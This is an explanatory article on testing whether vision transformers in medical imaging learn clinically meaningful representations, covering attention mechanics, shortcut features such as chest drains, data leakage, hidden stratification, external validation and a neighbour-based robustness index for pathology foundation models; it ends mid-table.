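# Testing whether vision transformers in medical imaging represent clinical meaning

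## Vision transformers, their representations, and what "meaningful" can mean

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. In medicine, researchers use them to classify diseases, detect lesions and trace their outlines. The network computes a list of numbers for each image, called a representation or embedding, and a small final layer uses it to produce the label. A classifier can give the right label for a wrong reason. For instance, its representation may encode the make of the scanner, which helps predict disease if the hospital with that scanner treats sicker patients. Accuracy alone cannot rule this out, so researchers have developed methods for examining the representation itself.

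*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as possible. *A survey of transformer-based architectures in medical image analysis* (2026) begins its literature search in January 2021, because medical use spread mainly after this first vision transformer and its variants appeared. Adoption is uneven between specialities. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026) covers 127 studies of photographs of the mouth, of which 115 used convolutional networks, the older standard design, and 25 used transformers, mainly from 2024 onwards. These counts pool all years, so they probably understate the share of transformers in recent work. For retinal images, *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield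 Retinal Imaging* (2026) lists several transformer classifiers and says that most studies in its area evaluate a single pretrained network, mainly on classification performance.

### From photograph to prediction

Clinics use colour photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to check for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retinal blood vessels. A photograph 384 pixels high and 384 wide, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, contains 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 numbers. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025), Shams, Islam and colleagues used images of this size with MIL-VT, a network for retinal photographs that Yu, Ma and colleagues presented in *MIL-VT* (2021). MIL-VT is a vision transformer of the "small" size with an extra module. A small model has 12 layers, vectors of 384 numbers and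 about 22 million adjustable parameters (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, 2020).

The network first cuts the photograph into square patches. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) works through an example with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a common choice, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network puts these in a row and multiplies them by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to get a vector of 384 numbers. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a capillary and one of the earliest signs of the disease, may take up only a few pixels of one patch.

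These vectors don't record where each patch came from, and later operations treat the patches as an unordered set. The network therefore adds a position embedding to each patch vector. Each position in the grid has its own embedding, a list of 384 learned numbers. These numbers initially contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from its training images which positions are next to each other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried position embeddings with the two dimensions built in and saw no significant gain.

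The network adds one more vector to the 576, called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. Its starting value is the same for every photograph, and training adjusts that value along with the network's other parameters. As the class token passes through the layers, it accumulates information from the whole image.

Each of the 12 layers consists of an attention step, in which the 577 vectors exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which processes every vector separately. For attention, the network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys together determine how much each patch contributes to the others. The values are the content that it contributes. Packed into matrices Q, K and V, with one row for each patch and one for the class token, they enter the formula from *Attention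 Is All You Need*:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. To update a patch, the network takes the inner product of that patch's query with each of the 577 keys, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides the resulting 577 scores by √d, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The patch's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming extreme when d is large. *Attention Is All You Need* reports that without this division, this kind of attention does worse than an alternative formula at large d.

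Each layer of the small model runs six such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices and with d = 64. One head may learn to link patches along a blood vessel and another to link patches of similar brightness, but the design does not assign these roles. The network joins the six outputs of 64 numbers into one vector of 384 and multiplies it by another learned matrix. With 577 × 577 weights per head, six heads per layer and 12 layers, one photograph produces about 24 million attention weights, so any single attention map shows a selection or an average of them.

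The feed-forward step expands each vector from 384 to 1,536 numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 384. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in. For the whole stack of vectors z, one layer computes

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

where MSA stands for the attention step with its several heads, MLP for the feed-forward step, and LN for a normalisation that brings each vector to a standard scale. The terms "+ z" and "+ z′" are skip connections: through them the incoming vector bypasses the computation.

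After the twelfth layer, the network normalises the class token once more, and the resulting 384 numbers are the representation of the photograph. Touvron and colleagues explain why these numbers hold information about the image. The image enters the network only through the patches, while the error signal during training enters only through the class token, so the network cannot predict anything unless attention carries information from the patches to the class token.

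The network reduces 442,368 numbers to 384, a factor of 1,152, so many different images must end up with nearly the same representation. Some of this loss is desirable, since a useful representation should drop the strength of the flash and the tilt of the camera. Tests are needed to determine which differences the network keeps.

The last part is the classification head. APTOS2019, a public dataset that Shams and colleagues used, has five grades of diabetic retinopathy: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. A linear head for these grades has 384 weights and one constant for each grade. To score a grade, it multiplies the representation by that grade's weights, then adds up the products and the constant. Softmax turns the five scores into probabilities. Because the head is so simple, it can predict grades accurately only if the representation already separates them.

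Some networks also build a representation from the patches. The extra module in MIL-VT uses multiple instance learning, a method for data in which a whole collection (here the photograph) has a label but its members (the patches) do not. The module combines the final patch vectors into a second representation beside the class token, and Shams and colleagues examined both. A test result holds only for the vector tested, so a published test should name that vector.

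### Pretraining, fine-tuning and foundation models

Vision transformers need many training images because they have to learn most of what a convolutional network has built in. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and its design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their vision transformers only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million everyday photographs, accuracy was a few percentage points below that of convolutional networks of comparable size. After training on 303 million images from an in-house Google collection, their largest model classified 88.55% of ImageNet test images correctly, matching the best convolutional network in their comparison. Touvron and colleagues then showed that a better training procedure removes much of the disadvantage. Their 86-million-parameter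 model reached 83.1% using only ImageNet images. Medical collections are usually far smaller than ImageNet, and *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes the need for large amounts of labelled data as a significant limitation in a field where annotations are scarce and expensive.

Developers therefore train in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a large collection of everyday or medical images. Pretraining may use human labels, or it may be self-supervised. *Transformer models in biomedicine* (Madan, Lentzen and colleagues, 2024) defines self-supervised learning as learning from pseudo-labels that the data's own properties supply. For example, a developer can hide some patches and train the network to predict them from the rest. In fine-tuning, the developer replaces the head with one that has an output for each label in the new task, then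 continues training on labelled images for that task. Fine-tuning often uses larger images than pretraining. Going from 224 to 384 pixels a side raises the number of patches from 196 to 576, so the developer interpolates the position embeddings to fit the larger grid.

Yu and colleagues released MIL-VT weights pretrained on a large collection of retinal photographs. Shams and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on two smaller collections, using 70% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

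A foundation model is a large model, pretrained on many images, whose representation developers reuse for many tasks. Some developers keep the pretrained network frozen and train only a new head. Their classifiers all share one representation, so if it mixes up disease with the hospital an image came from, they all have the problem. Other developers fine-tune the whole network, which changes the representation. A favourable test result for the original model is then weak evidence about the classifier that a hospital installs, so the tester has to repeat the test on the fine-tuned version.

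### Inside the layers

Vision transformers and convolutional networks can reach similar accuracy while processing an image quite differently. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared four vision transformers with two convolutional ResNets. For each attention head, they measured the average distance between a patch and the patches the head attended to, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. In the highest layers, every head attended to the whole image. A convolutional network's early layers, by contrast, can combine only neighbouring pixels, and its field of view widens layer by layer. Two large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not develop local heads in their early layers, and they performed much worse.

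Raghu and colleagues also compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between images in one layer match those in another. Transformer layers were much alike throughout the network, while ResNet layers fell into distinct stages. Skip connections explain much of the similarity between transformer layers. When the researchers trained transformers without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block were very different from those after it, and removing skip connections from a middle block reduced performance by 4%. In the first half of an intact network, the class token passes mainly through the skip connections. In the second half, the attention and feed-forward steps contribute much more to the class token, while the patch vectors pass mainly through the skip connections.

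These experiments used everyday photographs, and medical images may give a somewhat different pattern. But the design lets attention span the whole image from the first layer, so a letter that a radiographer has placed in the corner of an X-ray can affect the class token from that layer on. By the last layer, a patch's vector contains information from elsewhere in the image, so a bright square on a heat map does not prove that the evidence was in that square.

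### Comparing two representations

To say that two images have similar representations, a tester needs a measure. The most common is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the inner product, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the inner product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For a and (−4, 3), the inner product is 0, so the vectors are perpendicular and the similarity is 0. Vectors in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and vectors in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. Length doesn't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1. The calculation is the same for vectors of 384 numbers.

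A similarity of 0.9 does not always mean that two vectors are nearly identical, because the scale depends on the network. Touvron and colleagues gave their transformer an extra vector beside the class token and trained it to reproduce the label that a teacher network assigned to the image. The average similarity between the two vectors rose from 0.06 at the input to 0.93 after the last layer, although they were trained on different targets. When the researchers instead trained two class tokens on the same target, the similarity was 0.999. A tester who finds a value of 0.9 between two retinal photographs should therefore compare it with the values for ordinary pairs in the same network: photographs of the same eye, of two patients with the same grade, and of two patients with different grades.

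### Four properties under one word

According to Shams and colleagues, a semantically meaningful representation has stability, so that similar medical conditions have similar representations, and distinctiveness, so that different conditions have distinguishable representations. It should arrange images by features that matter to a clinician, such as changes in the retinal vessels, rather than by superficial visual similarity. They concluded that the representations they tested are not meaningful in this sense, because pixel changes too small to see could make one image's representation nearly match another's.

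The definition is a reasonable start, but it runs together things that can come apart. Two patients with the same disease are one matter, and one photograph before and after a faint change to its pixels is another. The definition of stability concerns the two patients, while the experiment altered single photographs. It also leaves open whether the classifier relies on the clinical information that its representation contains. Four properties cover the ground:

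- A finding is *readable* if a simple model can predict it from the representation.
- A representation is *organised* if images close together in it are clinically alike and images far apart are not.
- Information is *used* if the classifier's output depends on it.
- A representation is *stable* if clinically irrelevant changes to the image leave it almost unchanged.

A representation can be meaningful in one sense but not in another. Suppose it has only two numbers. The first, the camera number, is 10 for every photograph from hospital A and −10 for every photograph from hospital B. The second, the lesion number, is 1 if the eye has diabetic retinopathy and 0 if it is healthy. At hospital A, a diseased eye is then represented as (10, 1) and a healthy eye as (10, 0), while a diseased eye at hospital B is (−10, 1).

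The disease is perfectly readable here, since a threshold of 0.5 on the lesion number classifies every eye correctly. But the representation is badly organised, because the diseased eye from hospital A has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the healthy eye from the same hospital and −0.98 with the other diseased eye.

Whether the classifier uses the information about disease depends on the head. If most of the diseased eyes in the training data came from hospital A, training may produce a head that puts all its weight on the camera number. Removing every lesion from a photograph would then change the lesion number, as it should, but not the prediction. Suppose instead that the head relies only on the lesion number, but someone can move this number from 0 to 1 by altering the pixels of a healthy eye too faintly for anyone to notice. The disease is then readable in ordinary photographs and the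 classifier uses it, but the representation is unstable. Stability alone is not enough either, because a network that gave every photograph the same vector would be perfectly stable but useless for diagnosis.

The same reasoning applies to how a representation is organised. It may group ordinary photographs by disease and still fail when someone alters an image with a change computed to make it fail. The central disagreement over Shams and colleagues' conclusion is how much such a failure counts against clinical meaning, as opposed to robustness.

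Each property calls for its own kind of test:

| Property | Tests that address it |
|---|---|
| Readable | A linear probe, which is a linear classifier that the tester trains on frozen representations. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the representation as a few active features out of a large dictionary, can help to find what there is to read. |
| Organised | Comparisons of an image with its nearest neighbours, for example by the robustness index, which measures how far neighbours share the image's biology as against its medical centre. |
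| Used | Counterfactual images, in which the tester changes one thing, such as a lesion, and watches the output. Relevance maps, which assign parts of the image a share in the prediction, give less direct evidence. |
| Stable | Repeat photographs of the same eye, added noise, and projected representation matching, a search for a tiny change that gives one image nearly the representation of another. |

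The table omits test-set accuracy because accuracy does not isolate any of the four. In the invented example, the head that depends only on the camera number will score well on any test set in which hospital A again supplies most of the diseased eyes.

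## Checking what a high accuracy score rests on

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not a sign of the disease. The best-documented shortcut in medical imaging is the chest drain, a tube that treats a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by letting out air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A drain is easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, and patients usually get a drain only after being diagnosed.

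Suppose a test set has 1,000 chest X-rays, and 500 of them show a collapsed lung. Of these 500 images, 400 also show a drain. No healthy image does. A classifier that detects drains and nothing else gives these results:

| Images | Classifier reports a collapsed lung | Classifier reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with drain | 400 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung without drain | 0 | 100 |
| Healthy | 0 | 500 |

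The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased images it detects, is 400/500 = 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy images it labels healthy, is 100%. But it misses all 100 untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drain detector scores every treated patient above every healthy one and gives untreated patients the same score as healthy ones, so its AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Like accuracy, this high AUC doesn't show that the model is detecting drains instead of disease.

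Drain detectors are easy to build. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent designed one that took 30 minutes to train on a single graphics card. The detector found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%.

### Patients, duplicates and labels

Test images should come from patients with no images in the training data. ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing. If a patient has four images and one of them is in the test set, the probability that at least one of the others is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The network can then recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker and repeat the label from the training image. Putting all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this.

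A foundation model's pretraining data may also include the test images. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models, which learn from X-rays together with radiology reports. To avoid this leakage, they used only the official test portion of MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital.

Splitting by patient fails if a collection holds the same image under two patient numbers. Comparing files finds exact copies, but finding cropped or rescaled copies requires searching for pairs with unusually similar pixels or representations. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found duplicate images in PadChest, a Spanish collection, along with a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases. ChestX-ray14 contained a grey image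 with no visible anatomy.

The labels need checking too. Most large public chest X-ray collections use software to extract them from radiology reports, and such software handles negation badly. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that found nothing "to suggest pneumonia", which the software labeled as pneumonia. They also asked two radiologists to review a subset of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and the radiologists disagreed with a substantial number of them.

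Random label errors usually lower a classifier's score, but systematic errors can raise it. If a lung has re-expanded after treatment and the image still has a positive label, a classifier that detects only the chest drain is scored as correct, even though the disease is no longer visible. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites positive labels on post-treatment images as a known problem in ChestX-ray14. The paper addresses this by repeating the main experiment on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung pixel by pixel.

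### Prevalence

Accuracy depends on how common the disease is. In Pedersen and colleagues' PadChest test set, 82 of 21,770 images show a collapsed lung, so a program that labels every image negative is 99.6% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

Prevalence also affects how often a positive result is correct. If half the patients are ill, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is correct in 90% of its positive results. If 100 patients in 10,000 are ill, the same classifier finds 90 of them and raises 990 false alarms, so only 90 of its 1,080 positive results, or 8.3%, are correct. A developer who tests on a balanced set and then offers the classifier for screening should report the figure for the screening population.

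Rare diseases make it hard to compare groups. Only 4 of the 82 PadChest cases came from one of the two makes of scanner, so sensitivity for that scanner can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Pedersen and colleagues could not calculate a confidence interval for the AUC on that scanner.

When a disease is more common at some hospitals than others, a model can also use signs of which hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested convolutional networks across three hospital systems with 158,323 chest X-rays. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, performance varied substantially between hospital systems.

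### Subgroups

High average accuracy can hide a model's failure on a group of patients whom the labels do not separate from the rest. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification and tried three ways of finding it.

One check is to label subgroups in the test set by hand and compare the results for each. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, too few to lower the overall rate much. This method covers only the subgroups that someone has thought of beforehand.

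Another way is to look for a pattern in the errors. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a convolutional network trained on ChestX-ray14, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then labelled drains throughout the test set. Drains appeared in 80% of the images with a collapsed lung, the same share as in the invented example. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network did better than a pure drain detector, which would have scored about 0.5 on patients without a drain, but its overall AUC still overstated how well it detected collapsed lungs in those patients.

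In the third method, the researchers used an algorithm to automatically cluster the network's representations of all images with a collapsed lung. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. On a collection of limb X-rays, the same procedure failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that clustering may fail because training pushes networks to discard nuisance variation, so a difference in image quality that harms performance may leave little trace in the representation.

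A gap between subgroups can appear even if the network ignores the drain, because doctors often leave small collapses untreated, and small collapses are harder to see. One solution is to balance the groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in how well collapsed lungs are detected. The gap was significant under the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001) but not when drains were balanced between the sexes (p > 0.1), so drains probably explain much of it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* applies the same idea to demographic groups by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for each.

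The score also depends on which healthy images are used. In the invented example, comparing treated patients with all healthy ones gives an AUC of 1, while comparing untreated patients with the same healthy ones gives 0.5. Pedersen and colleagues instead gave each group its own negative images, so that the drain could not help the classifier within either group. Their classifier used the frozen image encoder of MedCLIP, a vision-language model, and reached an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The gap may be small partly because of this design and partly because of bad labels. A network labeled the images without a collapsed lung for drains and marked 46% of them as showing one. The researchers inspected five images by eye and found that three labeled "no drain" did show one.

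### External validation

External validation means testing on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven convolutional networks on each of four public collections and tested each network on all four. They used six labels, such as pneumonia and enlarged heart, and only X-rays taken from back to front, because the direction of the beam is itself a known source of differences. These are the AUCs for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, averaged over the labels:

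| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.828 | 0.563 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.516 | 0.873 | 0.505 | 0.841 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.538 | 0.664 | 0.914 | 0.882 |
| PadChest | 0.642 | 0.681 | 0.830 | 0.941 |

The internal scores, on the diagonal, are all above 0.8, while several external scores are close to chance. Different labelling rules cannot explain every drop, because CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR use the same labelling software and the networks still failed to transfer between them. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a classifier to identify an image's collection, and it was almost always right. Images therefore contain plenty of information about their source, as microscope slides do about the medical centre that prepared them.

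These drops are unusually large. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and the drop was 10% or less in 78% of these studies. Only 31% of all the studies in the review had external validation, and developers who expect a bad result may be less likely to test for one, so the true average drop could be larger.

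Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 had high accuracy on sources seen in training and poor accuracy on others. They suggest that the networks relied on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) likewise showed that COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how each hospital acquired its images. Performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, which included images taken almost a year later.

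A drop can also come from the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier reports disease. When Rafferty and Rajan tested the ResNet50 trained on CheXpert on MIMIC-CXR without changing its thresholds, average sensitivity rose from 0.838 to 0.899 but specificity fell from 0.786 to 0.323. In *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model*, a network for images from a swallowed camera capsule fell from 97.9% to 85.5% accuracy on external images, while its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.922. The network still ranked most images correctly, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. A clinic that installed the network unchanged would have missed much of the problem if it had looked only at the AUC.

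Good external validation fixes the network and its threshold in advance, uses labels that radiologists have checked, and includes enough patients in each important subgroup. It shows how well the classifier performs on the second hospital's patients and equipment, and that the score does not depend entirely on peculiarities of the training hospital. But it can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. If the second hospital also treats 400 of its 500 patients before the X-ray, the drain detector will again score 90%. If it treats only 250, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 75%. In an emergency department that takes every X-ray before treatment, the detector would detect none of the patients.

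### A baseline that sees only irrelevant parts

Another check is to hide the anatomy that a clinician would need and see how much of the score remains. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained convolutional networks on five versions of PadChest: full images, images without the lungs, images with only the lungs, and two more versions that used a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline. The rectangle matters because blacking out a lung along its exact outline still reveals its shape.

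Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the rectangle containing the lungs masked out reached an AUC of at least 0.74 on every disease tested. Some of this performance may reflect real signs of disease, since an enlarged heart or fluid at the edge of the lung can extend beyond the mask, but this is less likely to explain the result for pneumonia. As a baseline, the researchers also predicted each disease from the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, with AUCs from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks may therefore have relied partly on signs of age, sex or beam direction outside the mask. Networks trained on full images did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs.

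Results on retinal photographs were more reassuring. Networks detecting glaucoma relied on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, which is also what clinicians use to diagnose the disease. Networks trained and tested on full images had an AUC of 0.68. The AUC rose to 0.78 with only the disc visible and fell to 0.58 with the disc hidden, or 0.44 when a rectangle covered it. The collection had only 1,345 photographs, so small differences between these figures mean little.

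A baseline can also use a label that the image should give no information about. Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoids refried beans. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, it did so with moderate accuracy. Knees show no sign of this, so the network presumably used traces of who the patients were or where they had their X-rays.

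### Evidence from vision transformers and foundation models

Most of these cases involve convolutional networks, but much of the research on transformers omits the checks that would reveal the same problems. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* cites a study in which a Swin transformer, a variant that restricts attention to local windows, reached 99.9% accuracy on retinal scans. The review notes that this result and a similar one came from curated, single-source datasets and had no external validation.

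The drain problem also appears in foundation models. Five of the six vision-language models that Sourget and colleagues tested in 2025 detected collapsed lungs better in images with drains. The gaps ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision–recall score, a measure suited to rare diseases. The exception, CXR-CLIP, performed close to chance overall, so it had little accuracy to lose. The models had not been trained for this task specifically, which suggests that the shortcut was already in the pretrained representation. Later classifiers can inherit such shortcuts, as *SHORTKIT-ML* warns. Testers can also expose shortcuts by editing X-rays, as *RoentMod* did with existing foundation models.

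In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a vision transformer that had 144 attention heads and was pretrained on everyday photographs. One head often attended to the top-left corner of chest X-rays, where hospitals print text. By the researchers' criterion, it favoured the corner over the lungs in 123 of 200 images from a COVID-19 collection and in 158 of 200 from ChestX-ray14. They then replaced the corner with realistic tissue. In images where the head had favoured the corner, its attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, while in the others it hardly changed. After they fine-tuned the whole network on X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images.

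The experiment does not show that the text affects the diagnosis. When the researchers disabled the head in a fine-tuned classifier, 5.0% of the predictions changed, and images in which the head favoured the corner were no more affected than the others. Disabling three suspect heads changed 9.8% of predictions for images with this attention pattern and 11.7% for the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information. The classifier may instead make little use of the text, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. A more direct test would remove the text and measure the change in the prediction instead of the change in attention.

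The problem therefore persists in foundation models, at least for drains. These experiments show that vision transformers pick up irrelevant marks, but the evidence that their diagnoses depend on those marks is weaker.

### Equal scores from different representations

Two classifiers can pass every check with the same score and still have different representations. The invented retinal network from the first section had a camera number, 10 or −10, and a lesion number, 1 or 0, and its head could use the lesion number alone. Suppose a second network computes the same lesion number but has a camera number of 0.1 or −0.1. With that same head, the two networks give identical predictions for every photograph, but the cosine similarity between two diseased eyes from different hospitals is −0.98 in the first network and 0.98 in the second.

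Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, found something similar in real networks. They fine-tuned two versions of ResNet50, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a radiology dataset of similar size. The seven medical tasks included detecting pneumonia in children's X-rays, knee injuries and skin lesions. On the children's X-rays, both versions reached an AUC of 0.987. When the researchers trained the head first and then the whole network, the ImageNet version had the highest score on six of the seven tasks, though often by a small margin. The margin was larger on microscope images of lymph nodes, where the ImageNet version reached 0.944 and the RadImageNet version's best result was 0.897.

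To compare the representations, they used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the numbers in each of two layers such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the same set of images. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Because the weights can undo any stretching, the method would rate the two invented retinal networks as identical, and any difference it finds between other networks cannot be due to scale alone.

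Training on the same task made the two networks' layers less alike, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The layers became less alike than those of two networks with random, untrained weights, but the networks' predictions became more similar. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. On average over the seven tasks, the fine-tuned networks were both right or both wrong more often than this formula predicts. This may be because some images are hard for any network, but Juodelyte and colleagues also raise the possibility that both networks had learned the same misleading cues.

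They tested only ResNet50 and one measure of similarity, so the size of the effect in vision transformers is unknown. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget and colleagues describe a later study by the same group that shows the practical risk. Convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet performed about as well on chest X-rays and CT scans as those pretrained on RadImageNet, but shortcuts affected the ImageNet versions more. A hospital comparing only their ordinary test scores could not have known which was safer.

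## Checking whether neighbouring images share a disease or a hospital

A tester can check a representation for a hospital's influence before anyone trains a classifier on it. The tester takes an image, finds the images with the most similar representations, and counts how many share its disease and how many share its hospital. In the invented retinal network from the first section, this count would show that the representation groups eyes by hospital, which test-set accuracy would not reveal.

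Researchers have developed this test mainly on microscope slides. A laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue, stains it purple and pink with haematoxylin and eosin, and scans the slide. Laboratories differ in how they do each step, so the same tumour can look more purple in one hospital's slides than in another's. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process whole, so developers cut it into small images called tiles, and the vision transformer cuts each tile into patches. A pathology foundation model computes one representation per tile.

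### Counting neighbours

For each disease, the tester first chooses the same number of tiles from every medical centre. If all the tumour tiles came from one centre, the neighbours of a tumour tile would share both its disease and its centre, whichever of the two the network had encoded. The tester then computes each tile's representation with the network frozen and lists the k tiles whose representations are closest to it by cosine similarity.

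De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned the counts into a single number, the robustness index:

R_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here i runs over all the tiles and j over the k nearest neighbours of tile i. The letter y stands for the biological class, such as the cancer type, and c for the medical centre. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts the neighbour pairs that share a class, and the denominator counts those that share a centre.

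Suppose a tester examines 10 tiles with k = 50, which gives 500 neighbour pairs. If 300 pairs share the class and 400 share the centre, R = 300/400 = 0.75. Both totals include any pair that shares the class and the centre.

The value of R expected by chance depends on the dataset, so an R below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the centre dominates. With two equally common classes and five equally common centres, a randomly chosen neighbour shares the class half the time and the centre a fifth of the time. A representation containing no information would then have an R of about 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so an R of 2 would be below chance. With five classes and two centres, again equally common, chance is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so an R of 1 would be a good result. A tester should calculate the chance value before interpreting R, or estimate it by shuffling the representations among the tiles and recomputing R.

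The ratio also doesn't show how large the two shares are. R is 1 if 90% of neighbours have the same class and 90% come from the same centre, and also if both shares are at chance. A report should therefore give both shares as well as the ratio.

### Ten pathology models

De Jong and colleagues applied the index to ten public foundation models. They used 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection, covering cancers of the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach from five centres. Only 20 of the 25 combinations of cancer and centre were available, and each supplied 10 slides with 10 tiles per slide. In this set, a random neighbour has a 21% probability of sharing the cancer type and the same probability of sharing the centre, so random neighbours would give an index of 1.

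With k = 50, only Virchow2 had an index above 1. The table shows the index for six of the models, with the accuracy of linear classifiers that predicted the cancer type or the centre from the same networks. For the two Virchow models, these accuracies are for the class token alone.

| Model | Robustness index R₅₀ | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |
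| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
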